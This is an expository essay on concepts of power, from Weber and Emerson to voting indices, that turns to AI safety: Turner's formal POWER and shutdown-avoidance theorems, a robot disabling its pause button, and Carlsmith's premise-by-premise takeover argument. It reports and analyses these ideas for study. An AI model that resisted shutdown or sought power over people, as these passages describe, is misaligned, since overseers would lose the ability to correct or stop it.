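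### Authority

Authority is power that rests on others accepting a person's or body's right to decide. Weber distinguishes three grounds on which people may accept it:

- Legal authority rests on a belief in rules, and in the right of those who hold office under the rules to give orders. People obey the office, so an official has authority only within its limits.
- Traditional authority rests on a belief in long-standing custom. People owe loyalty to a particular chief or lord, whom the same custom binds.
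- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person whose qualities seem exceptional, such as a prophet or a war hero.

Charismatic authority seems to come closest to power through personal gifts, but followers' recognition still decides whether a leader has it. Weber therefore treats a hero, a shaman and a possible swindler alike. A leader who goes too long without benefiting followers is likely to lose this authority. Weber reports that in China, droughts, floods and defeats counted as signs that the emperor lacked the required virtue, and might even force him to abdicate.

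Weber distinguishes authority from other sorts of influence. A big bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel because they can't afford to refuse its terms, but it has authority over them only if it can expect them to obey its orders, whatever the orders are. He also does not count influence that comes from "skill in sport or in discussion" as authority. Ana's skill at chess may win her influence in the club, but it gives her no authority over the other members.

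People can accept authority without believing in it. Weber notes that some obey out of habit, some for personal advantage, and some because they are too weak to do anything else. He counts a system as legitimate if people treat its claim to legitimacy as valid to a significant extent. But he considers self-interest a rather unstable basis for the relationship between a ruler and his staff, and observes that every system of authority tries to encourage a belief in its legitimacy.

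### Four sources of power

Weber's bank and his prophet both have influence, but of such different kinds that it is hard to see how either could exchange theirs for the other's. The sociologist Michael Mann built a history of human societies around this difference. In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), he distinguishes four sources:

- Ideological power comes from control over the beliefs, norms and rituals through which people make sense of their lives.
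- Economic power comes from control over how people produce, distribute and consume what they need.
- Military power comes from organised physical force.
- Political power comes from the central regulation of a territory, which is the business of a state.

Mann separates military power from political power, though many writers treat them as one because Weber defined the modern state by its monopoly of legitimate force. His reason is that many states in history did not control all the armed men on their territory. Conquest and government also require different organisation. An army wins by concentrating its soldiers, but to administer a province it has to spread them out, which makes them weaker. Ancient conquerors often solved this problem by leaving local rulers in place, which meant giving up some of the control they had won.

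The quarrel between Pope Gregory VII and the German king Henry IV shows that one kind of power does not always convert into another. In 1076 Gregory, who had no army to match Henry's, excommunicated him and released his subjects from their oaths of loyalty. German princes who already resented Henry threatened to abandon him unless the Pope lifted the excommunication, and in January 1077 Henry crossed the Alps to beg for pardon at the castle of Canossa. Gregory excommunicated him again in 1080, with much less effect. Henry took Rome in 1084, and Gregory died in exile the next year. Gregory held the same office and imposed the same penalty both times, but the second time too few princes had their own reasons to act on it.

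Wealth can be just as hard to convert into political power. The Bardi and Peruzzi banks of Florence lent large sums to Edward III of England and had no means of making him pay when he defaulted. Both banks collapsed in the 1340s, though historians disagree about how much the default contributed.

Mann sees the four sources as entangled. States tax merchants to pay soldiers, for example, and rich people buy newspapers. He also holds that no source is decisive in every period and that each works through its own organisations. Somebody who wants to turn one kind of power into another therefore needs the cooperation of people in a different organisation, who may want something in return or refuse.

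Mann also distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some of them have over others. Who Rules America's *studying power* cites both Weber's and Dahl's definitions as accounts of the distributive kind. Collective power can lead to distributive power. Farmers who dig a canal together can grow more food, but somebody has to supervise the digging and share out the water, which gives the supervisors power over the rest. The farmers may obey even if they far outnumber the supervisors, because only the supervisors have an organisation. Mann calls this being "organizationally outflanked".

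### Why resources are not power

Tanks, money and votes may give people power without being power themselves. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for reasoning that confuses the two, such as concluding that a general has more power than his enemy because he has more tanks. The term builds on work by Anthony Kenny, who uses whisky as an example. Whisky has the power to make people drunk, and the vehicle of this power is the alcohol in it, which is distinct from the power itself. The amount of alcohol in a bottle helps us predict its effect, but the effect also depends on who drinks it.

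Morriss also warns against the opposite mistake, the "exercise fallacy", which treats power as if it existed only while someone was using it. Whisky can make people drunk even while the bottle stays closed. So researchers can't measure a person's power just by counting how often they got their way, or just by listing what they own. They have to ask what the person could bring about if they chose to.

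Morriss draws a second distinction, between ability and ableness, because "could" is ambiguous. An ability is what somebody can do given suitable conditions, while ableness is what she can do in the conditions that actually hold. A poor man has the ability to eat caviar, since he is physically capable of it, but he lacks the ableness because he can't afford any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities separates similar meanings of "can". A woman may be able to understand French because she knows the language, because she could learn it, or because she is now awake to hear it. A language examination tests the first of these and provides little evidence about the last.

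The distinction matters when we compare people in different positions. A trained surgeon without an operating theatre has the ability to remove an appendix but not the ableness. We look at ability when deciding whom to train or hire, but somebody who needs an operation tonight will care about ableness. Ableness also changes more easily, because other people can grant it or take it away without doing anything to the surgeon.

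Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that reducing power to resources is no fallacy if we measure the resources relationally. The power of money depends on how it is distributed. A million pounds gives its owner a great deal of influence in a town where everyone else is poor, but very little in a town of millionaires. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. Because resources measured this way depend on other people's positions, we cannot infer a person's power from a list of her own assets. *The ontology of power* (2013) gives the example of Dick Cheney, the former American vice-president, who was powerful at some times and not at others because his access to "levers of power" and to social networks changed, though he himself did not.

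Students of international relations face the same problem, which *Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979) calls "the paradox of unrealized power". States that look strong often fail to get their way against weak ones, as the United States did in Vietnam. One common explanation is that the strong state lacked the skill or will to use its resources. Baldwin prefers the explanation that the resources were wrong for the purpose, and that the state "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". For example, bombers with nuclear weapons may deter an attack on the United States, but they were little use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

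Lack of skill is sometimes the right explanation, and Baldwin doesn't rule it out. But it is too easy to use after the fact, because an analyst who overrated a state can always say that its leaders lacked resolve. Baldwin wants analysts to specify in advance who is trying to get whom to do what. He compares this to asking an architect whether he plans to build a birdhouse or a cathedral before judging whether he has enough materials.

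Economists can avoid much of this trouble because money is fungible, meaning that it can readily be exchanged for many other things. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for the leadership of a group of poor countries. Baldwin accepts that some political resources are more fungible than others, and expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to rank high. But he thinks none of them comes close to money's fungibility in the market. Some resources even become handicaps in a new setting, as the threat of nuclear attack would for a candidate for mayor of New Haven.

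### Power and dependence

If the value of a resource depends on what other people need, we might do better to start with their needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson did this. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that treating power as an attribute of a person is a recurrent flaw in research on the subject. Someone may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so to say that "X has power" is "vacant" unless we add over whom. His own theory starts from a short equation:

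P(AB) = D(BA)

P(AB) is the power of A over B, which Emerson defines as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. D(BA) is the dependence of B on A. It rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can reach those goals without A. Emerson leaves open how these two factors combine, because he considers that an empirical question. We can therefore use the equation to predict whether power will rise or fall, but not to calculate how much power A has.

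A person's power over others can change even when her abilities do not. If a village has only one doctor, her patients depend on her heavily, so she can insist on high fees and inconvenient hours. If a second doctor opens a practice, the first has less power over her patients because they can go elsewhere, though her skill is unchanged. An epidemic would increase her power again. Hobbes similarly wrote that an able commander fetches a great price in war but not in peace, and that the buyer sets the price.

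Dependence is usually mutual. The doctor needs her patients' fees, so they have some power over her. Emerson measures A's advantage as P(AB) − P(BA), which is A's power over B minus B's power over A. If the two are equal, neither side has an advantage, but both may still have a lot of power over each other, as in a close marriage or a partnership that both sides depend on heavily.

Emerson expects unequal relationships to be unstable, and identifies four changes that would make them more equal. In the village, the patients might come to care less about what the doctor offers, or they might find another doctor. The doctor might come to care more about something the patients can give her, such as status. Or the patients might form an association and bargain together, so that she could no longer replace a patient who refused her terms with one who accepted them. Emerson traces authority to this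 last process. When people combine into a group, they form norms and roles, and authority is the legitimised power that goes with a role.

To apply the equation to the gunman, we have to say that his victim "depends" on him to stay alive, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. The equation works well for bargaining, employment and friendship without any stretching. Emerson knew that his concept was very general, and saw this as an advantage because it covers most of the forms of power that other researchers had listed separately.

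### Votes and voting power

Voting is the clearest case of the difference between resources and power, because we can count both. Suppose an assembly has three parties. A and B have 49 votes each and C has 2, and a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes to pass. No party can pass anything alone, but any two can together, so C is worth exactly as much to a potential partner as A or B, despite having only 2 votes.

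The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way of measuring this in 1965. His method is to list every combination of voters that could pass a proposal. A member of a combination is critical if the proposal would fail without her vote. A voter's share of power is the number of times she is critical, divided by the total for all voters. The following table applies the method to the assembly with quotas of 51 and 52 votes.

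| Parties in favour | Votes | Critical parties, quota 51 | Critical parties, quota 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C | proposal fails |
| B and C | 51 | B and C | proposal fails |
| A, B and C | 100 | none | A and B |
| Share of power | | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 0 |

With a quota of 51, each party is critical twice out of a total of six, so each has a third of the power. Raising the quota to 52 leaves C with no power, even though all three parties have as many votes as before. C's 2 votes can't lift A or B from 49 to 52, and A and B don't need them when they agree.

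A and B's apparent gain at C's expense is partly an effect of dividing by the total, since each of them is critical twice under both rules. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed two other measures that show what has changed. The first is the power to prevent action, the proportion of winning combinations that a voter could defeat by leaving. For A this rises from 2 out of 4 to 2 out of 2, so A now has a veto. The second is the power to initiate action, the proportion of losing combinations that a voter could turn into winning ones by joining. For A this falls from 2 out of 4 to 2 out of 6. The new rule therefore makes it easier for the large parties to block proposals but harder for them to pass their own.

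Banzhaf studied the governing board of Nassau County in New York, where in 1964 the six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a proposal, and none could pass without two of them, so the member with 21 votes had no more power than those with 2.

Banzhaf's index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, which makes it closer to a measure of ability than of ableness. If A and B detest each other and the quota is 51, nothing can pass without C, which then has much more than a third of the influence. If A and B agree about everything, C's votes make no difference. Dowding identifies resources with the rules of the game and attributes this part of an outcome to luck, because it depends on whose preferences happen to coincide. The index also ignores details of procedure that can matter.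 Dowding mentions studies of American state supreme courts, where each judge has one vote. The court's decision went with the first voters more often when the judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order.

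## The mathematical definition of power in AI safety

Banzhaf's index puts a value on a voter's position before anyone knows what the voters want. Researchers in AI safety had a similar problem, because they wanted to predict whether advanced AI systems would seek power but did not know what goals those systems would have. Some expected highly intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals, while others thought this expectation came from imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) hoped to clarify the dispute by proving theorems. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they proposed a quantity called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. It is the average value an agent can secure from a given state, taken over many possible goals, so it belongs with the definitions of power-to.

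### States, actions and rewards

The definition uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in one of a set of states, such as the squares of a board, and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent receives as reward for every step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the agent's reward over time.

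The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full value, so if γ is 0.5, a reward three steps ahead counts for an eighth. An agent with a γ of 0.99 gives later rewards much more weight.

The definition is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state whose POWER we want to know.
- V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows an optimal policy.
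- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. We subtract it because the agent is already there and can't change it.
- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which stands for the goals the agent might have.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with three doors. Each door leads to a room that the agent can never leave, and the reward in each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the rewards are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and γ is 0.9, an optimal agent enters the 0.8 room. Its discounted future rewards then add up to 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8. This calculation gives the reward of the best room whatever the value of γ, so the POWER of the hall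 is the average of that best reward over all possible draws.

With n doors, the chance that every room is worth less than x is x^n, so the best room is worth n/(n + 1) on average. POWER is therefore 3/4 for three doors, 2/3 for two and 1/2 for one. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. It offers only one future, so its POWER is also 1/2, rather than 0, because a random reward function is as likely to assign a high reward to shutdown as to any other state. Each extra door adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6 to the POWER of the hall, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

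### What "most" means

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has more POWER for most reward functions, where "more options" and "most" have technical meanings.

A state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other state's futures plus at least one more. For example, a hall with doors to two rooms has more options than a hall with a door to one, because we can match the single room with either of the two and have one left. The comparison includes only futures that would be the best choice under some reward function.

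To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They then count the reassignments in which the agent could do better from one state than from another. Suppose one hall leads to a single room, another leads to two different rooms, and the three rooms' rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to distribute these rewards. The one-room hall is better in the two where its room gets the 0.9, and the two-room hall is better in the other four. The theorem is that, whichever rewards we start with, the hall with more options is better in at least as many reassignments as the other, though the counts are sometimes equal. The same result holds for probability distributions over reward functions.

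"Most" may therefore mean only a modest majority. It is also a count of reassignments, not the probability that anyone will build an agent with those rewards. Engineers don't choose reward functions at random, and if they deliberately put the 0.9 in the single room, the other four arrangements are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

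A further theorem concerns the behaviour of agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, the limiting case of γ = 1. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. Shutdown is one such state, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player. Death leads to one "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of futures open, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

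The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In a counterexample in the same paper, one action gives the agent access to three lasting outcomes, with a POWER of 3/4. Another gives faster access to two of the same three, with a POWER of 2/3. If rewards are random, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time despite its lower POWER, because the first is slower and is worth taking only when the third outcome is the best.

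These results apply to perfect agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption that agents are perfect. It covers many "retargetable" ways of making decisions, which we can redirect towards a different outcome by changing a parameter, such as the reward. Any method that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies.

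Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the existing theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and environment, such as that the agent adds up rewards step by step. He instead models choices as decision trees and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but he also proves that no measure of power with this property can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, then, knowing that power is useful isn't enough to predict what an agent will choose. He expects better predictions for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

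Turner and colleagues say that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and Thorstad argues that such theorems are much weaker than the argument for existential risk requires.

### Position and skill

V\* assumes perfect play, so any two agents in the same state have the same POWER, given the same γ and the same distribution of goals, even if one is brilliant and the other chooses at random. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, Υ, compares different agents across the same environments, whereas POWER compares different positions for the same perfect agent. A model with no network connection and an identical copy that runs a power grid have the same Υ but would probably have very different POWER.

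The assumption of perfect play can give strange results. Some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that an ordinary customer has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues use this example to introduce a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

They then describe a world with five permanent end states. Three are easy to reach, but the other two each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again random between 0 and 1, an agent's POWER in this same world depends on what it knows. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has learned how to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and a perfect agent has 5/6.

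This version links computational capability to power, since better planning brings more POWER from the same position. But when an agent has only one course of action available, planning better makes no difference to where it ends up.

### Someone else at the doors

So far the agent has been alone. Now suppose a guard can close two of the three doors before the agent chooses (this example is not from Turner and colleagues). The agent still chooses optimally, and the rewards are random as before.

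| What the guard does | Agent's reward if the rooms are worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Closes no doors | 0.8 | 3/4 |
| Closes two doors at random | 0.53 on average | 1/2 |
| Closes the best two doors | 0.3 | 1/4 |

The agent's POWER falls by two-thirds between the top and bottom rows, though its skill never changes. With a hostile guard, it has even less POWER than an agent in the shutdown state. But the guard can do this much damage only if it knows the agent's goal. If the agent keeps its goal secret, the guard can't tell which rooms the agent values, and the agent's POWER can't fall below 1/2.

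The example captures resistance reasonably well, because opposition from the guard lowers the number. It also roughly captures dependence in Emerson's sense, because the agent's result ranges from 1/4 to 3/4 depending on what the guard does, and this range would shrink if the agent found another way into the rooms.

The definition leaves out authority. The agent has a POWER of 3/4 whether the guard accepts its right to choose a room, has taken a bribe, is afraid, has fallen asleep or doesn't exist. Predicting whether the doors will still be open next week requires knowing which of these is true, because a bribed guard may raise his price and a frightened one may call for help.

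POWER can also include power over the guard, but only if the modeler adds an action, such as persuading or threatening him, that makes him open the doors. Because the modeler has assumed that this action works, the model can be used to calculate how much the influence would be worth to the agent, but not to show that a capable agent would have it.

Turner and colleagues recognise much of this gap. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents in their environment.

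### POWER with several players

Stavrianos extended the definition to games with multiple players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised. Each player has a goal, drawn from a known probability distribution, and a strategy for pursuing it. A player's POWER is the highest reward she could expect given the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals she might have. It is highest when the other players do whatever she wants and lowest when they all work to sabotage her.

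Stavrianos's main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, when two beginners play chess, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, their rewards always add up to 0. But each plays so badly that the other could win by playing well, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both played perfectly, the sum would be 0.

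We can apply this to the hall by assuming that the guard's reward is always the opposite of the agent's. If the guard closes two doors at random, the agent's POWER is 1/2. The guard's own POWER is −1/4, because he could hold the agent to 1/4 by closing the best two doors. If he learns to do so, his POWER is still −1/4, but the agent's falls to 1/4. Stavrianos describes the same effect in a reply to readers, where a player who improves gains no POWER but the opponents lose some.

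Stavrianos suggests a general principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss, and that this becomes more pronounced as agents get smarter. The theorem supports this only for constant-sum games, where the players are in total conflict by assumption. If all the players want the same thing, they can all have a lot of POWER, and Stavrianos suspects that the sum of their POWER is then at its maximum. Most relations between people, or between people and machines, fall between these extremes. One reader found the theorem close to obvious, since a better player in a constant-sum game must leave less for the others, though he came to like it more after discussing the details.

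The definition takes resistance into account, because the other players' strategies may oppose the player whose POWER we are measuring. But it holds those strategies fixed, so it leaves out the power that comes from changing them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel gives up an option, yet she may force her opponent to swerve. Turner used this example in the discussion to show a kind of power that the definition was not meant to cover. Much of politics involves making credible threats and promises, so this is a large omission for anyone interested in social power. The definition also leaves out authority, except as a pattern in how the other players behave.

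Researchers have also calculated POWER on gridworlds, simple maps on which an agent moves from square to square. On a three-by-three grid, an agent that cares only about its next step has a POWER of 3/4 in a corner, where it can stay or move to either of two squares, and 5/6 in the centre, where it has five choices. In a maze, every junction is valuable to a short-sighted agent, but a patient one has the most POWER near the middle of the maze.

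A patient agent, however, has similar POWER in states it can easily move between. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in a single step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses a lot of POWER mainly through steps it can't easily reverse, such as shutdown.

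Other gridworld experiments placed two agents on the same map, one representing a human and the other a dominant AI. Even when their final goals did not conflict, the agents on average ended up competing for useful positions. This is some evidence for power-scarcity outside constant-sum games, but it comes from a handful of small artificial worlds in which the agents could not sign contracts, appeal to a court or pay each other for a position.

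### Influence over other agents

*Defining dangerous AI*, a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that artificial general intelligence is the wrong concept for identifying the most dangerous systems, because it doesn't reflect how other agents affect what a system can do. The article proposes a formal measure called "power-intelligence", which is an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain several agents.

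Power-intelligence covers only environments that contain other agents, so a human society can have more than the negligible weight it has in Legg and Hutter's formula.

The article treats competition, dependence and complementarity as separate relations between agents, so it addresses dependence more directly than POWER does. It also separates the capacity for influence from the incentive to use it harmfully. An AI is "dangerous" in the article's sense only if it has high power-intelligence and its relations with other agents might give it an incentive to harm them. A very influential system that depended on people's goodwill might therefore count as less dangerous than a weaker one that competed directly with them.

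Power-intelligence covers every kind of influence, so it doesn't measure authority separately. Since it describes an agent's capacity across many environments, identical copies of a model should presumably score the same wherever they run. A high score would be better evidence of political skill than a high score on a programming benchmark, but it wouldn't show whether a particular copy had access to anyone worth influencing.

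### Empowerment

To calculate POWER, someone must choose a distribution of possible goals. Empowerment, an older measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does not use goals. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine the later state of its environment. Formally, it is the channel capacity between the agent's actions and later states, which is the largest amount of information about the actions that an observer could recover from those states.

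In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a chosen number of steps. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the hall with three open doors, and 0 for a hall with one. It is also 0 whenever the guard leaves one door open, whether he closed the best two or chose at random. Empowerment is the same in these cases because it doesn't take into account how good each room is.

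The measure can also count influence that is no use to the agent. If the contrary son in Dahl's example always did the opposite of what his father told him, the father would have one bit of empowerment, even if he never noticed the pattern.

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending on an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, its value depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. In another, empowerment is the same in two worlds, although the agent can choose its intermediate and final states independently in only one of them. They believe a revised measure could handle such cases.

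Empowerment has been more useful for studying how one agent affects another. In games with a human player, a computer-controlled agent behaves like an adversary if it tries to minimise the player's empowerment, and helpfully if it tries to maximise it. Resistance can reduce an agent's empowerment by closing off states or making the results of its actions less predictable. But the measure doesn't distinguish a person who obeys from a machine that responds to a switch, so it can't represent authority. It also doesn't show dependence, because an agent has the same empowerment whether it can open a door itself or relies on somebody who always opens it on request.

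### Giving people more power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) turn the usual concern around and ask how an AI system could have the goal of increasing human power. Their system makes no attempt to learn what people actually want. It estimates how likely each person is to reach each of the many goals she might have, and combines the results as follows:

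W = log₂ (the sum of P(g)^ζ over all possible goals g)

W is the person's power in bits, and P(g) is the probability that she reaches the goal g when she pursues it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals she can reach reliably count for more. Suppose ζ is 2. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, there are four goals she can reach with a probability of 1/2. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though more outcomes are possible.

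In calculating P(g), the system assumes that people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and have beliefs about how others will behave, which may come from social norms. More options are therefore not always better. Under the simplest assumptions, the best number of options to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right action. If β and ζ are both 2, that is about six. A system that maximised empowerment would instead offer the person as many options as possible.

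Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power with a formula that penalises inequality. With their preferred settings, each person contributes −1/X to a total that the system tries to raise, where X is the sum inside the logarithm. Someone with two certain options contributes −1/2. If she loses one, she contributes −1, and the total falls by 1/2. Anyone else who already has at least two options contributes −1/2 or more, and that contribution stays below 0 however many options we add, so it can rise by less than 1/2. No gain for one such person can therefore make up for reducing someone else from two certain options to one.

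Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small gridworld with one robot and one human. A locked door stood between the human and her goal, a green square, but the robot didn't know the square was her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to be helpful without knowing what a person wants, at least when there is only one person and one obvious obstacle. The test can't show how the system would divide power between people whose goals conflict.

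This measure is the closest of these to social power. It accounts for resistance, because other people's behaviour affects each person's chance of reaching her goals. It partly covers authority, because the system takes norms into account and has an incentive to make binding commitments, such as a promise to respond to certain commands in certain ways. But the formula treats norms only as predictions about behaviour and has no term for whether people accept a rule as legitimate. Heitzig and Potham also admit that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals.

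Dependence is the most serious omission. If the robot opens every door on request, the human's score is high, even though she would be stuck if it stopped. Emerson would say that the robot had gained power over her by making itself necessary. To correct this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even try to reduce human power, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. They also expect that a system might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

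Their analysis of off switches shows how the measure can conflict with authority. A system with a pause button and a button that destroys it would usually enable only the pause button, because it couldn't help anyone after being destroyed. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. Under this formula, an owner's legal right to stop the system would matter only if being able to stop it helped people reach their goals.

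## The takeover argument, premise by premise

A robot that disables its pause button so that it can go on helping people is resisting its owners for the sake of a goal they gave it. Carlsmith worries about systems that would resist people for the sake of goals nobody meant them to have. He argues that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he divides the argument into six premises:

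1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, plan as agents, and understand what they could do with more power.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use.
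4. Power-seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given. The table shows the probability Carlsmith assigned to each premise in 2021 and what "power" means in that premise.

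| Premise | Probability | Meaning of "power" |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | Skill at tasks that bring social power |
| Incentives | 80% | The same skill, as something useful to whoever builds or buys the system |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | Power-to |
| Power-seeking | 65% | Power-to in the full statement, power-over in the summary |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Social power, which humans lose |
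| Catastrophe | 95% | Social power |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

In Carlsmith's argument, capability has to turn into social power at the disempowerment premise, and he treats that step as uncertain. None of his premises is simply that the more capable party has more power. Even assuming that AI systems have already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, he thinks humanity is more likely than not to keep control. He calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps his premises onto a slightly different set of claims, also separates seeking power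 from disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith also avoids the definition of intelligence that caused problems for Patel. He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at such things as planning, learning and communicating, and says explicitly that he doesn't mean better at achieving objectives. Social power could still enter his argument unnoticed through his definitions of advanced capability and power.

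### Who gains when a task goes well

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities refers to tasks that bring significant power but does not specify who receives it. A hacker who breaks into a bank's network has the access herself. With research, the power usually goes to whoever owns the results or has the standing to act on them. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, which gave the United States government enormous power. In 1954 that government revoked his security clearance, ending his influence on nuclear policy.

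Some tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as hacking and persuasion, can empower whoever performs them, even without any official position. Others, such as scientific research, engineering, and business or military strategy, mostly empower a company or an army, which may or may not reward whoever did the thinking. High scores in research are therefore weaker evidence of danger from the AI system itself than equally high scores in persuasion. In a related footnote, Carlsmith observes that a great hacker who tries to gain power through journalism, but writes badly, is not much of a threat.

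One of his own thought experiments shows how one group can do the work while another benefits. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans, confine them to a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan election campaigns. The users, not the chimpanzees, win seats in the senate or make a billion dollars. But anyone who refuses to use the chimpanzees falls behind, so people rely on them for more and more, and sooner or later the chimpanzees find opportunities to take power for themselves.

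Carlsmith's systems need no particular opportunities to act in the world, and one that can only answer questions may still count as an agent. He avoids the equivocation of counting a system as capable because its work would empower its owner, then concluding that the system itself has power.

The definition only identifies candidates for social power. Carlsmith also needs the premise that systems whose work can confer power will come to hold some of it. He supports this premise by pointing to competition between users and to the systems' usefulness in emergencies such as pandemics. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a hypothetical case and on general facts about incentives. He admits that similar pressures exist in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, without always causing a race to the bottom on safety.

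### From useful power to power over people

In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment, which is power-to. But in the summary at the start of his report, the fourth premise is about systems that seek "power over humans". The full statement of the premise omits "over humans" and refers only to seeking power in unintended and high-impact ways.

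The two claims need different support. Carlsmith says that power, as he defines it, is useful "almost by definition". That does not establish that power over people is useful to most agents. A system that rents a second server and stores a backup there has improved its chances of achieving its goals without getting anybody to do anything they would not otherwise have done. Anyone who argued that power is useful by definition, and that AI systems will therefore seek to rule people, would be equivocating on the word "power".

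Carlsmith fills the gap by claiming that money, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence are useful for a very wide range of objectives, and that a system able to recognise this will tend to pursue them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means help with almost any goal and will therefore be widely pursued. Carlsmith insists that this thesis is empirical and could turn out to be false of the systems people build.

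Carlsmith's main example from real AI is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb over the walls. This is a small case of gaining power over opponents by limiting what they can do. However, the game was very simple, Carlsmith questions how much planning the agents did, and nobody had tried to discourage them from grabbing things.

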